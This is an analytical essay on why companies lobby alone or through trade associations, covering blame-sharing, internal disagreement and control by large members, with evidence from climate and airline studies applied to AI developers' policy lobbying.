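Disclosure reports also miss some lobbying entirely. Nagaraj, in a study that uses smartphone locations to look for unreported meetings, points out that a company can comply with US law without disclosing anything if its lobbyists report spending less than 20% of their working time on lobbying. A company's own staff can probably lobby without reporting it more easily than an association that exists partly to lobby, so the data may understate how often firms act alone.

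None of the studies directly tests whether firms use an association to protect their reputations. A firm's spending figures would look the same whether it wanted the association to take the blame for a broad tax cut or wanted to share the cost of lobbying for it.

### AI contracts and chip licences

The research suggests that whether a company lobbies alone or through its association on an AI policy depends on how much of the benefit would go to that company alone, how far the association's members disagree, whether the company would have to reveal anything confidential, and whether legislators would give more weight to a united industry. The evidence is weakest for the last factor, since it consists mainly of a correlation between joint lobbying and tariffs.

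Firms have clear reasons to lobby alone for a government contract. If OpenAI and Google compete for the same defence contract, they can't both win it, and making a good case may require details of pricing, security or unreleased models that neither would want to share with an association that includes its competitors. The same would apply to Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft. A united industry position wouldn't help either, because the agency has to choose between the bidders.

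An association can still lobby on the rules that apply to every contractor, as ITI did in its March 2026 letter on supply-chain designations.

Chip licences are similar. A cloud company that wants permission to send restricted chips to its own data centre abroad has good reason to apply alone, because the benefit is private and the application may reveal who its customers are and how much computing power it plans to build. The general rules on who needs a licence affect many companies, so an association is a more natural choice for lobbying on them, provided its members agree.

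ITI's members did not agree on the three chip bills. The research on disagreement helps explain why Anthropic stated its own position, but not why ITI went ahead without Anthropic.

### Preemption of state AI laws

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is better suited to joint lobbying. If Congress blocked state rules on AI models, every developer those rules covered would benefit, including any that hadn't lobbied for it. Arguing that companies would otherwise face fifty different sets of rules requires little confidential information. The argument may also be more persuasive from a whole industry than from one company that finds a particular state law inconvenient.

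If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft wants preemption, these are good reasons to lobby for it through an association, even if the company has nothing to hide. A developer's decision to do so is therefore weak evidence that it is ashamed of the position. It is equally weak evidence of public spirit, since a shared benefit can be very profitable for each company.

Companies are more likely to disagree over what should replace the state laws. A federal bill could apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or exempt models whose weights anyone can download. Clauses like these would favor some developers over others, much as the alcohol provision in the 2017 tax law favored some companies. A company might reasonably support preemption through its association while its own lobbyists work on how the bill defines a covered model.

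The SANDBOX Act combines shared and private benefits in another way. Any AI company could apply for relief under it, so AI companies have reason to support the bill together. But each application would concern one company's product, so that company would have reason to pursue it alone.

Meta, which backed the bill in its own name alongside several associations, spent $30.0 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Legis1, a provider of lobbying data. That was the fifth-highest total of any organisation, compared with $71.2 million for the US Chamber of Commerce. A company with that much money can add its name to a letter at almost no cost in staff or fees, so its decision to sign is likely to depend more on how the public and its own employees would react.

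## Avoiding blame for unpopular positions

In 2020 the European Union began debating Euro 7, stricter limits on tailpipe emissions from cars. Volkswagen, Europe's largest carmaker, left the lobbying to the European and German carmakers' associations and took no public position on the proposal. Robert Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, responded to the public consultations itself and arranged meetings with European policymakers.

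In *Collective irresponsibility*, Toenshoff (2026) attributes the difference between Volkswagen and Bosch to reputation. Volkswagen sells cars to the public, has outside shareholders and had already been through an emissions scandal. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its car parts business doesn't sell directly to consumers. Neither cost nor disagreement explains the difference. Volkswagen employed more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch did, there was no significant disagreement within either industry, and both companies complained about the cost of the new standards.

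A year later, the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines, and Volkswagen lobbied in its own name for strict carbon dioxide targets. The company had ambitious plans for electric cars, so this position was good for its image.

The example doesn't prove Volkswagen's motive. Bosch also sells power tools and household appliances under its own name, so it has more reason to worry about consumers than the comparison suggests.

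### Secrecy, deniability and blame-sharing

Secrecy, deniability and blame-sharing can each make a position hard to trace to one company, and they protect the company in different ways.

Secrecy means that outsiders don't know the company is involved. A company that gives money to a political non-profit with undisclosed donors keeps its involvement secret until somebody leaks the donor list. Association lobbying is often less secret, since many memberships are public and associations publish many of their letters.

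A company has deniability when outsiders know that it belongs to an association but can't establish that it shares the association's position. NetChoice gives each member some deniability by noting that its testimony may not reflect the views of every member. A leaked email showing that one member had asked for the testimony would remove that member's deniability.

Sharing blame protects companies even if outsiders believe that every member agrees with the association. A passenger who thinks all airlines oppose a fuel tax may be annoyed with all of them but has no reason to switch airlines, so each airline loses little business over the lobbying.

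### Why associations end up with unpopular positions

Customers who see a company's lobbying can learn what it wants and get a hint of how ready it is for regulation. A carmaker that fights an emissions limit probably makes cars that are far from meeting it.

Toenshoff assumes that an association's position is usually an average of what its members want, weighted toward the members that put more effort into influencing it. If all the members hold the same unpopular position, a company worried about how its customers will react will keep quiet and let the association speak. If they all hold a popular one, the company will also speak up to get some of the credit.

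When members of a trade association disagree, a company with the more popular position gains from lobbying in its own name. Arguing inside the association does little for its reputation, because outsiders can't see those arguments. A company with an unpopular position would hurt its reputation by lobbying openly, so it puts its effort into the association. The association then tends to move toward the unpopular side, unless both sides push so hard that it can't take a strong position.

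A trade association can withstand public disapproval because its income comes mostly from dues. It has to please its members, and some of them value it for saying what they would rather not say themselves.

Toenshoff suggests that this cover from blame may be the only private benefit large companies need from an association, which would help explain why they pay dues when they could benefit from its lobbying without joining. But a company outside the association can deny responsibility even more easily, so cover is a weaker reason to join an association than to use one the company already wants to influence.

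The theory applies only to companies large enough to lobby alone, and only if the people they offend can go elsewhere. For example, a water company with a local monopoly risks little by offending its customers.

### Companies' climate lobbying and their associations'

InfluenceMap, a non-profit that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, scores more than 450 large companies from 0 to 100 on how well their lobbying fits the goals of the Paris Agreement. It gives each company a second score for its associations' lobbying. Toenshoff used these scores to compare consumer-facing companies with the rest. About 38% of the companies counted as consumer-facing, meaning they earned at least a quarter of their revenue from retail customers who could identify them and buy from a competitor instead.

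Consumer-facing companies looked greener relative to their associations than other companies did, by about 7 points overall and about 5 points within the same sector. Some companies, such as oil companies with petrol stations, were hard to classify. When Toenshoff counted these as half consumer-facing, the difference within sectors fell to 3.6 points, according to the supplement to *Collective Irresponsibility*.

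The difference in scores comes from both the positions companies took and when they stayed silent. When a company and its associations both took a position on the same topic, such as carbon taxes, consumer-facing companies took the greener position in 72% of cases and other companies in 63%. When associations were clearly hostile to climate policy, consumer-facing companies were silent in an estimated 33.5% of cases, compared with 26% for other companies. When associations clearly favoured climate policy, those figures fell to about 4% and 10.5%.

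The figures on silence are more convincing evidence than the difference in scores. If consumer-facing companies were simply less interested in climate policy, they would be quieter whichever side their associations took. The difference in scores is easier to explain without any concern for reputation. Apple's own lobbying scored 86 and its associations' lobbying scored 64, but a technology company may belong to broad business associations alongside energy companies that want quite different policies.

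The data also can't show whether a company and its association lobbied on the same bill, only that they addressed the same topic. Even consumer-facing companies spoke up in about two-thirds of the cases in which their associations were hostile.

### An experiment with airline customers

Companies have reason to lobby this way only if customers react differently to a company's lobbying than to an association's. Toenshoff tested this in a survey experiment with 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. All participants read about the carbon emissions of air travel and two EU proposals, a tax on jet fuel and a stricter emissions trading system for airlines.

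The survey then varied whether respondents read each of three news items: that an unnamed airline had lobbied against the proposals, that a different airline had lobbied for them, and that the association Airlines for Europe had lobbied against them. This 2×2×2 design gave eight versions.

Respondents next imagined booking a holiday in another European country and chose between flights on the two airlines. They chose once with equal prices and three times with the airline that supported the proposals costing €4, €8 or €30 more. The table shows how much each version of the news raised the share who chose the supporting airline, compared with people who read no lobbying news.

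| Lobbying news that respondents read | Shift toward the supporting airline |
|---|---|
| Opposing airline only | 28 points |
| Supporting airline only | 28 points |
| Both airlines | 38 points |
| Association only | 2 points (not statistically significant) |
| Association and opposing airline | 21 points |
| Association and supporting airline | 30 points |
| Association and both airlines | 36 points |

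News of the association's lobbying alone had almost no effect on which airline people chose. Yet about 72% of the respondents who read only this news guessed that each airline was a member. These respondents also rated both airlines' flights about half a point less attractive on a ten-point scale. They blamed both airlines but had no better one to switch to, so sharing the blame protected the airlines with little help from secrecy or deniability.

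Customers could still have punished the whole sector by taking the train. Across the four countries, news of the association's lobbying did not make respondents significantly more likely to choose the train, or more willing to fly less in future. Italy was a partial exception, as respondents there who read about the association were about 9 points less likely to choose either airline over the train. With several countries and outcomes tested, that result may be due to chance.

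Lobbying through the association gave an airline little protection from blame when a competitor publicly supported the proposals. When respondents read that the association opposed the proposals and one airline supported them, the shift toward that airline was 30 points. Most of these respondents still thought the supporting airline belonged to the association, but they didn't hold the association's position against it. The shift grew to 36 points when an opposing airline also lobbied openly, so that airline was still better off leaving the argument to the association.

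The 28-point effect is an average across the four prices. At equal prices, the shift after news of the opposing airline's lobbying was only 14 points, and 36% of respondents still chose that airline. When the supporting airline cost €4 more, its share rose from 10% to 49% after the news.

These people had just read about lobbying and weren't spending their own money. Real travellers rarely see an airline's position on fuel tax when they book, and Toenshoff expects their reactions to be smaller. Some of the information reaches them through the press. According to the supplement, 710 companies and 148 associations appear in articles on climate lobbying in ten British and Irish newspapers between 1989 and 2020, with BP appearing 371 times.

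Companies may also lobby through associations because they overestimate the risk of a backlash. One association representative told Toenshoff that member companies were "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying. An executive who would have to answer for a boycott might prefer to let the association speak, even if a boycott was unlikely.

The experiment covers only consumers and climate policy, and most respondents favoured the proposals. The effects were much smaller among respondents who were less worried about climate change or less supportive of the proposals. A company whose customers are divided or indifferent therefore has less reason to use an association to avoid blame.

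### What happens when hidden political spending comes out

Management researchers have studied how investors react when a company's hidden political activity becomes public. They measure abnormal returns, the part of a change in share price that broader market movements don't explain.

In September 2014, after an accidental disclosure, the New York Times named 91 companies that had given money to a non-profit controlled by the Republican Governors Association. *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity* (Werner 2017) studied the 66 that were publicly traded. Their abnormal returns were positive on average, especially in heavily regulated industries, but negative for companies that had recently faced a shareholder resolution asking them to disclose their political spending.

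*Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) repeated the analysis with a 2011 leak of companies that sponsored the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state legislators, and this time found a negative average return. *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, an article by Texas McCombs, the University of Texas business school where Werner teaches, reports that more than 59% of the 169 companies had negative returns. The average loss ranged from 0.06% to 2.66%, depending on the time frame.

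Investors in both cases learned of hidden spending, so secrecy alone can't explain why they reacted differently. Werner attributes the difference to investors seeing the governors' group as a legitimate way to gain access, whereas ALEC was already controversial for its positions on gun laws and voter registration. The article adds that trade associations and companies' own lobbying seem more above board than secret contributions. Since many memberships are already public, a company probably risks less by belonging to an association than these studies suggest.

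Companies may also need to hide their political activity because politicians want them to. In *Corporate Political Power*, Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021) compared two kinds of spending by S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2009. Donations from a company's political action committee are easy to trace to a particular politician, but lobbying reports seldom show which politicians a company approached. The traceable share of spending was about 25% higher for companies whose reputations were one standard deviation above average than for those one standard deviation below.

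Shanor and colleagues argue that politicians don't want voters to see them taking money from a company with a bad reputation. McDonnell and Werner similarly found, in *Into the Dark*, that after consumer boycotts the targeted companies' political action committees gave less to campaigns, while the companies' lobbying spending and their chief executives' personal donations rose. A legislator might likewise prefer to cite a letter from an industry association rather than one from an unpopular company, even if both make the same argument.

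Neither study measured lobbying through associations. Shanor and colleagues recognise that companies with poor reputations might use it, but doubt it plays a central role in the United States. Individual firms carry out most corporate political activity, most associations don't focus on politics, and competitors struggle to agree on what to say.

Jia, Markus and Werner (2023), in *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness*, offer a theory of when law-abiding companies hide their political activity. They distinguish organisational concealment, such as having a think tank lobby for the company, from informational concealment, where the company manipulates public information to hide its lobbying. According to Texas McCombs' *What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, their model predicts more concealment when hiding takes few resources and when a legislator is hard to win over. It also predicts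 more concealment on issues where the company would receive most of the benefits or bear most of the costs.

The prediction about benefits and costs suggests that secrecy and blame-sharing suit different kinds of lobbying. A company can leave the argument to an association and share the blame when a rule would help the whole industry, but a company that would benefit alone has nobody to share the blame with and so has more reason to keep its involvement secret. The model is theoretical, and predictions about concealment are hard to test with data.

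### The cost of sharing a reputation

Sharing blame protects a company from its competitors but can leave the whole industry less popular. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram describe an industry's reputation as an intangible commons. Every company's performance depends on it to some extent, so each can suffer from what the others do.

This creates a problem much like the one Olson described. Suppose an association has ten members, and defeating a popular safety rule would gain one of them $5 million and the others nothing. The association defeats the rule, but its campaign costs the industry $8 million in lost goodwill, spread equally among the members. The company that wanted the campaign loses $800,000 of goodwill and comes out $4.2 million ahead, while the industry as a whole is $3 million worse off.

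An association could refuse to campaign for an unpopular position. Tucker (2008), in *Trade Associations as Industry Reputation Agents*, interviewed people at associations representing Britain's 24 largest business sectors and modelled the reputational incentives that connect associations, their members and outside groups. Those groups include regulators, financial analysts, employees, suppliers and the media. An association that manages its industry's reputation with these groups has a reason to avoid positions that would embarrass every member.

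This doesn't fit easily with Toenshoff's account, in which associations take unpopular positions because members want them to. Both accounts can be true of the same association at different times. In the airline experiment, customers blamed the whole sector but kept flying, so members had little reason to stop their association from taking such positions. They would have more reason if customers left the sector or legislators came to distrust the association.

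In their study of the New York Clearing House Association, a group of banks, Yue and Ingram argue that an industry can protect its reputation by regulating itself if it can punish and exclude members. An association that depends on a few large members for much of its budget may struggle to threaten them with exclusion.

### Who could punish an AI developer

Consumers could switch between AI chatbots more easily than between airlines. Somebody who dislikes OpenAI's lobbying can use Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini instead, often for free. These three companies therefore have reason to worry about how their lobbying looks, if their users hear about it. Leaving Meta's social networks is harder because it means leaving friends behind, and Microsoft sells much of its software to organisations that can't replace it quickly.

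Meta and Microsoft both backed Senator Cruz's AI framework in their own names, as the theory would predict if their customers are less able to leave. But two companies are too few to test the theory, and they may not have thought supporting the framework was embarrassing.

Employees may be a bigger threat. According to Texas McCombs, investors punished ALEC's sponsors more when the sponsors' staff leaned liberal, probably because they expected those companies to have trouble keeping and recruiting people. It lists Amazon among the companies whose giving didn't match the political leanings of most of their employees. AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, who can find well-paid work elsewhere if they object to what their employer is doing.

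An association also protects a company less from blame by its employees than from blame by the public. Staff can ask their own policy team what the company told the association, and they may notice if they don't get a straight answer. Anthropic has recruited many people who care about AI safety, so it probably has more to lose than most companies if its association fights a safety bill. For the same reason, it benefits from publicising positions its staff will like, whether or not it gives anything up by holding them.

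Business customers may want something different from the public. A bank that uses AI to process loan applications might dislike strict rules as much as the AI's developer does, or might welcome them because they make the product easier to trust. A developer that sells mainly to businesses could therefore oppose a popular bill without upsetting many of its customers.

Companies have a harder time hiding their positions from legislators and regulators, because those are the people being lobbied. A congressional aide who regularly meets an association's lobbyists may have a good idea of which member companies care most about a bill. Legislators can also react to a company's public reputation. Shanor and colleagues cite research by McDonnell and Werner, which found that companies facing boycotts received fewer federal contracts and fewer invitations to testify before Congress. This finding matters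 to any AI developer that sells to the government.

Shareholders can demand disclosure at Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Resolutions on political spending and lobbying at Fortune 250 companies averaged 23.4% support in the decade before 2021, according to Shanor and colleagues, compared with 15% for other social proposals. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders control most of the votes, so a resolution they oppose can't pass, but it can still draw attention to what the company's trade associations are doing.

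### How much cover a small sector gives

The airline experiment suggests that a trade association can help protect its members from blame even in a sector with few companies, such as frontier AI development, as long as no competitor publicly disagrees. Respondents had only two airlines to choose from, and news of the association's lobbying didn't make them prefer one over the other.

In a small sector, outsiders can more easily tell which companies support or oppose a rule. If an association opposes a rule that would apply only to the most capable AI models, they can guess that at least one of the five developers wanted it to. Each developer that publicly supports the rule reduces the number that could be behind the opposition. The remaining developers would lose some deniability, and customers or staff who favoured the rule could move to a developer that supported it.

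AI developers' trade associations have many other members, which makes it harder to tell who wanted the association to take a position on a broader issue. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce might oppose a state AI law because retailers or insurers that use AI asked it to.

Anthropic's public support for the chip bills put it in a similar position to the airline that supported climate policy. People who favoured tighter export controls had a reason to prefer Anthropic to a competitor that stayed silent and let ITI speak for it. Anthropic may have sincerely believed in the bills, but its public support also had commercial value, and the dispute alone doesn't show how much each mattered to its decision.

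Google and OpenAI could each have distanced themselves from ITI's letter by publicly supporting the bills, but silence alone wouldn't prove that either was using ITI to avoid blame.

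## How disagreement among members lowers the common position

When a trade association's members disagree about a proposed rule, its position depends on how it combines their views. An association that needs every member's consent ends up with a lowest-common-denominator position, the strongest position that every member can accept. The member least willing to accept the rule then has a laggard veto, the power to stop the association from supporting it.

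People who follow climate lobbying often use the lowest common denominator to explain why associations fight laws that some of their members support. *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) cites sources who blame a lowest-common-denominator mentality for such lobbying by US industry groups. But a member veto alone can't explain why associations fight these laws.

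### Five firms and a safety rule

Suppose five firms belong to an association, and a legislature is considering a safety rule where none exists now. On a scale of strictness where 0 means no rule, the firms prefer levels of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each firm accepts any level that is closer to its preferred level than 0 is.

| Firm's preferred level | Accepts levels up to | View of a bill at level 7 |
|---|---|---|
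| 1 | 2 | Worse than no rule |
| 3 | 6 | Worse than no rule |
| 5 | 10 | Better than no rule |
| 7 | 14 | Better than no rule |
| 9 | 18 | Better than no rule |

If all five firms must consent, the association can't back a rule above 2, because the first firm would prefer no rule to a higher one. The other four would all prefer a rule of 5 to no rule, but the first firm can still block it.

Majority voting would lead to 5, the median, because three firms prefer 5 to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher. If the most reluctant firm's preferred level fell from 1 to 0.5, the median would stay at 5, but the limit under unanimity would drop from 2 to 1.

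The weighted average in Toenshoff's theory counts every firm's preference, but gives more weight to the firms that put in more effort. Equal weights would again give 5. If the laggard's effort earns it half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.125 × (3 + 5 + 7 + 9) = 3.5

The laggard lowers the association's position by 1.5 points, but that position is still stricter than any the association could support under unanimity. Even if the laggard had all the weight, the association would ask for a rule of 1.

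### Why a veto leads to silence

Suppose the legislature takes up a bill at level 7. Three firms prefer it to no rule and two don't. An association that needs unanimous consent can't support the bill, but it can't oppose it either, because the three firms that prefer it can block opposition. It can say nothing, or it can talk about matters everyone agrees on, such as paperwork and deadlines. A unanimity requirement alone should therefore lead to silence or vagueness, so loud opposition needs a further explanation.

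Members that would lose from a bill may have much more at stake than those that would gain. Suppose a bill would cost one firm in an association $100 million and another $10 million, while the other three would gain $3 million each. The first firm has also been blocking the association's support for a tax change worth $5 million to each of those three. If it stops blocking the tax change in return for a campaign against the bill, and both efforts succeed, each of the three comes out $2 million ahead. All five firms can then agree to oppose the bill, even though three of them would have gained from it.

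Firms with popular views may also not bother to argue for them inside the association. The weighted average of 3.5 is equally far from the bill and from no rule, so the association has no reason to prefer either. If the firms that want 7 and 9 stop arguing internally and lobby in their own names, and the laggard keeps half the weight, the average falls to 2.5. The association then prefers no rule to the bill, although three of its five members still support the bill.

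### How much agreement associations require

The political scientists Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter emphasised in 1963 that business associations tend to act only when their members are nearly unanimous. Egerod and colleagues think political scientists accepted this too readily and paid too little attention to counterexamples, including some the three had found themselves.

The US Chamber of Commerce used majority voting at its first meeting in January 1913, according to *Group Talk* (Libgober and Li, 2024). But the vote the paper describes, in favour of a permanent tariff commission, was 715 to 9, so the Chamber could have taken the same position under almost any standard of near-unanimity.

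Libgober and Li also explain why an association might want a voting rule that sometimes keeps it from taking a position. A legislator who distrusts business has reason to ignore firms that lobby separately, since each would probably recommend the policy whatever it privately knew. An association's support is more informative if the legislator knows how much agreement the association requires, because its members could have withheld that support. In Libgober and Li's model, a large enough association with a suitable voting rule can persuade a legislator whom no number of firms lobbying separately could persuade.

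For *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy* (2015), Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson studied eight associations' public positions and responses to EU consultations, and interviewed ten people, including association staff, environmental campaigners and a former aide to a member of the European Parliament. One association representative described getting as close to unanimity as possible, and said that position papers almost always had a footnote naming an organisation that disagreed. The same person said some newer associations were more relaxed about majority positions.

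An association can note a member's objection in a footnote and still take a position, so a single objector has less power than it would under a strict veto. In the five-firm example, if the association can proceed without the first firm, the limit on what it can support rises from 2 to 6. ITI also went ahead with its letter on the chip bills despite Anthropic's disagreement, and described the letter as a broad consensus.

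Some companies don't know what position their association is about to take. Zinnbauer (2025), in *How poor governance and opacity in business associations can blindside member companies*, describes established German firms that faced press questions about normalising the far right because their business association had taken a political stance without their knowledge.

### Members that care more

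The interviews by Fagan-Watson and colleagues suggest that effort matters as well as formal consent. BusinessEurope, a federation that lobbies the EU for business in general, works out its positions in groups of company representatives. The former parliamentary aide said that the most interested companies had the most influence in these groups. A campaigner added that the experts in the climate and energy group came mainly from energy-intensive companies, and that some had been there for years. A software company that disagreed with such a group could have little influence if it never sent anyone.

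In consultations in 2012 and 2013, BusinessEurope and the associations for chemicals, paper, steel, metals, and oil and gas production all broadly opposed structural reforms to the EU's carbon market. Eurelectric, the electricity industry's association, wanted the EU to commit to cutting emissions by at least 40% by 2030. Associations therefore don't always resist climate policy, but these positions don't show how each one settled its internal disagreements, and ten interviews are too few to establish what most associations do.

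Meager heard a similar account from former chief sustainability officers at three large US technology companies. One said that a few members, typically fossil fuel companies, drive associations' climate positions because climate policy threatens their existence, while for other members it is a "nice to have". Government affairs staff at these companies valued the US Chamber's work on cybersecurity, data privacy and tax, and put up with its climate lobbying.

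This resembles the trade in the five-firm example, except that nobody needs to make an explicit deal. The technology companies would rather ask for other things. But the witnesses had lost these arguments inside their own companies, so they may have been inclined to blame somebody else's lobbyists.

At least 37 companies have stated in public filings that their climate positions differ from their associations', according to Meager. That is few compared with the thousands of businesses the associations represent, but small firms have little reason to publish such comparisons, so their silence doesn't mean they agree.

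### Carmakers and the 2035 engine phase-out

The carmakers' dispute over the EU's plan to phase out combustion engines by 2035 is hard to reconcile with a unanimity rule. Volkswagen, Ford and Volvo, which were more prepared than their competitors to sell only electric cars, lobbied for the phase-out. Powerful car industry associations lobbied against it, as Toenshoff reports in *Collective Irresponsibility*. If these associations had needed every member's consent, any of the three companies could have stopped its association from opposing the phase-out.

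If the three carmakers put their effort into public support while their opponents worked inside the associations, Toenshoff's theory would explain why they didn't prevail. But they may also have been in the minority, in which case the associations were following most of their members and no laggard was holding them back. The public positions of three companies can't rule this out.

### Airlines and contrail monitoring

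Toenshoff's other example concerns the effects of aircraft on the climate apart from their carbon dioxide emissions, chiefly the effects of condensation trails, or contrails. EU law required airlines to monitor these effects from January 2025. In Toenshoff's account, Airlines for Europe pushed for weaker monitoring, while two of its members, Ryanair and easyJet, wanted comprehensive monitoring. The airlines' own documents suggest that the two members' positions were closer to the association's than Toenshoff describes.

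On 3 May 2024, Ryanair, easyJet and Wizz Air (2024) urged the European Commission not to limit monitoring to flights within the EU. They pointed out that intercontinental flights were 6% of the total but produced 52% of carbon emissions. They criticised the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines worldwide, but didn't mention Airlines for Europe. In *Why the EU MRV on Non-CO2 Emissions Should Be Voluntary*, Walsh (2024), who leads IATA, confirmed that it had written to the Commission in April to object to compulsory reporting.

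Airlines for Europe (A4E, 2023) had set out its own position the previous December. It complained about the administrative burden and argued that the science was too uncertain to calculate the effect of a single flight. Its main recommendations didn't address whether monitoring should include long-haul flights, the question that divided its members.

In April 2024 the association asked the Commission to monitor only a sample of flights, according to InfluenceMap's LobbyMap profile *Airlines For Europe (A4E)*. Ryanair, easyJet and Wizz Air also suggested a sample, as long as it included long-haul routes. In May the association helped propose that until 2027 airlines should report only what they could "usefully contribute". The three airlines wanted a stronger rule, with mandatory reporting from the start, so Toenshoff is right that there was some disagreement.

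Still, this is much closer to a lowest-common-denominator position than the campaign against the engine phase-out was. Airlines for Europe complained loudly about burdens all its members shared but said little about the scope of the rules. Members that wanted to exclude long-haul flights could leave that argument to IATA.

For the first two years, the Commission limited monitoring to flights within the European Economic Area and to the UK and Switzerland. The campaign group Transport & Environment blames this limit on lobbying by the older, long-haul airlines. The monitored flights account for only 33% of European aviation's contrail impact, according to the group's *67% Europe's aviation contrail climate impact ignored*.

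Airlines for Europe later urged the Commission to postpone any obligation to reduce non-CO₂ effects until after 2027, a request that would suit all its members (*Concerns and Requests Regarding Non-CO₂ MRV and Mitigation Under EU ETS*, 2026).

### Whether associations express what members privately want

Another explanation is that associations express what most members privately want and the companies' public statements are misleading. A company can win goodwill by supporting a popular rule, and it gives up little if its association is likely to defeat the rule anyway. Historians and political scientists have also questioned how well associations' activities matched their members' preferences in older disputes. Egerod and colleagues cite a debate between David Broockman and Peter Swenson over business and the growth of the American welfare state.

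The airlines' later behaviour gives this explanation some support. InfluenceMap's *Airlines and European Climate Policy* reports that easyJet, Wizz Air and Ryanair came to favour including flights between the EEA and the rest of the world in EU climate policy. In June 2026, however, the heads of Ryanair and easyJet joined those of Air France-KLM, Lufthansa and the owner of British Airways in a letter opposing EU carbon charges on flights leaving Europe, as Abnett and Plucinska reported in *Airline CEOs warn EU plan to expand carbon costs will raise fares*.

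The low-cost airlines may still have the same goal even though their demands have changed, although a sceptic could conclude that they supported wider climate rules only until somebody proposed to charge for them. The June letter also asked the EU to lower airlines' existing carbon costs to the level of a United Nations scheme for international flights. Airlines that fly mostly within Europe want equal treatment with their long-haul competitors, and both cheaper permits on short routes and new charges on long ones would help with that.

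Companies can also be divided internally. Dominic Gogol of the We Mean Business Coalition, which campaigns for corporate climate action, told Meager that a company's lobbyists and tax team may not support, or even know about, a climate target that its board has approved. If the association hears mostly from those lobbyists, it may represent their views accurately while contradicting the chief executive's public promises.

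Microsoft's case shows how hard it is to infer a company's view from its public statements. According to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, Microsoft broke with the California branch of the US Chamber to support the state's climate disclosure rules, but also wrote that its policy goals and the Chamber's were "generally in alignment". Both statements could be sincere, since the Chamber lobbies on far more than climate.

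Comparing public positions won't show which explanation is right. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessing Trade and Business Groups' Positions on Climate Change* (2013), which examined 14 associations, cautions that a group's position may represent only some of its members. Finding out which ones requires other evidence.

The most useful evidence would be records from before the association chose its position, such as confidential ballots, drafts and minutes. If an association opposed a rule and most members had privately opposed it too, the association was representing them. If most members had supported the rule or were indifferent while a few wrote the drafts, those few probably got their way by caring more. Huempfer studied American trade policy from 1945 to 1967 using such archives, including those of the US Chamber and the National Association of Manufacturers, and argues that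 they reveal disagreements the groups' public statements conceal.

Researchers studying a current dispute can rarely get such records, but they may get companies' correspondence with officials through freedom of information requests. A company that publicly supports a rule and privately asks officials to weaken it probably agrees with its association more than it admits. Researchers can also look at changes in membership. If the most reluctant member leaves and the association soon supports the rule, that member was probably blocking its support, whereas an unchanged position suggests that other members shared the objection.

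## How much the largest members control

An association with hundreds of members may take its positions from three or four of them. Olson thought small members tended to exploit large ones by letting them pay for lobbying. But large members may benefit from paying if the association argues for their positions in the whole industry's name.

*Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 empirical studies of how competing firms act together. It distinguishes representative collective action, which reflects the interests of all participants, from controlled collective action, which a few large firms or the association's own staff direct. The representative kind was more common in the studies, though researchers don't choose associations at random. Control by large firms was most common in mature industries with a few big companies and many small ones.

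A large company can influence an association through its votes, its dues, a seat on the board or a threat to leave. These don't always go together. Suppose one company pays an association $400,000 a year and 80 smaller members pay $20,000 each, for a total budget of $2 million. If every member has one vote, the large company has about 1% of the votes but supplies 20% of the money. Losing it would cost the association as much in dues as losing 20 small members. If the company also has a seat on the board, it can argue about a position before most members hear of it.

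The association's staff may also reasonably doubt a company's threat to leave if the company relies on the association's data or contacts in state capitals.

### Equal votes and unequal dues

Egerod and colleagues asked the US tax authority for the governing documents of 328 randomly chosen business associations and received usable ones for 112. About three in four of those 112 had voting rules that most people would recognise as democratic.

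| Voting rule | Share of the 112 associations |
|---|---|
| One vote for each member | 46% |
| Equal votes for ordinary members, none for some other classes, such as honorary members | 22% |
| Every member sits on the board, with one vote each | 9% |
| Votes in proportion to resources or money contributed | 10% |
| Only board members vote | 6% |

When an association was founded seems to have affected whether the tax authority still had the association's documents, so the percentages are a rough guide to associations in general.

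The US Chamber of Commerce's model bylaws let local chambers either give each member one vote or give members more votes the more they invest, up to ten. Under the second rule, the large company in the example could have ten votes out of 90, or 11%, if the small members had one each. That is far more than under equal voting but well below its share of the budget.

Dues vary among members much more than votes do. Of the 1,013 associations for which Egerod and colleagues had the information, 87% charged some members more than others. But at the median ratio between the highest and lowest dues, 3.8 to 1, the large company in the example would pay only $76,000, less than 5% of the budget. The highest-paying member typically pays only about a third more than the next highest. In most associations, then, published dues don't make any single company indispensable, although several large ones might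 be if they acted together. Published dues exclude sponsorships and any extra money a company gives for a particular campaign.

### Which companies get board seats

Associations' tax returns name their directors but usually not the companies those directors work for. Egerod and colleagues therefore matched the names on the returns of 1,695 associations with BoardEx, a database of company directors and senior managers.

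Among publicly traded companies, those with a seat on an association's board typically had more than eight times the assets of others in their industry. In an average year, about 8% of the companies without a seat reported doing their own federal lobbying. Companies with a seat were 25 percentage points more likely to report it than others in their industry.

These comparisons don't explain why large companies get the seats. The companies may demand seats in return for their dues, but smaller members may also vote for them because a well-known company makes the association look important, or because no other member can spare a senior executive.

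The researchers could link only a few directors to public companies: 4% in the median association. The others included people from private companies, other associations and state chapters, as well as people whose names were too common to match. So the study shows that large public companies are more likely than small ones to get a seat, but not that they fill most of the seats.

### When a company that lobbies joins the board

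A board seat matters more if the association acts differently after a company takes it. Egerod and colleagues tested whether an association became more likely to lobby the federal government after a company that lobbied joined its board. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

Suppose 10% of associations lobby one year and 12% the next, perhaps because Congress has taken up a tax bill. If the share rises from 10% to 15% among associations that just gained a director from a company that lobbies, only three of those five points count as the new director's effect under this design. The actual study used the years in which associations had no such company on their boards to estimate how likely each would have been to lobby without one.

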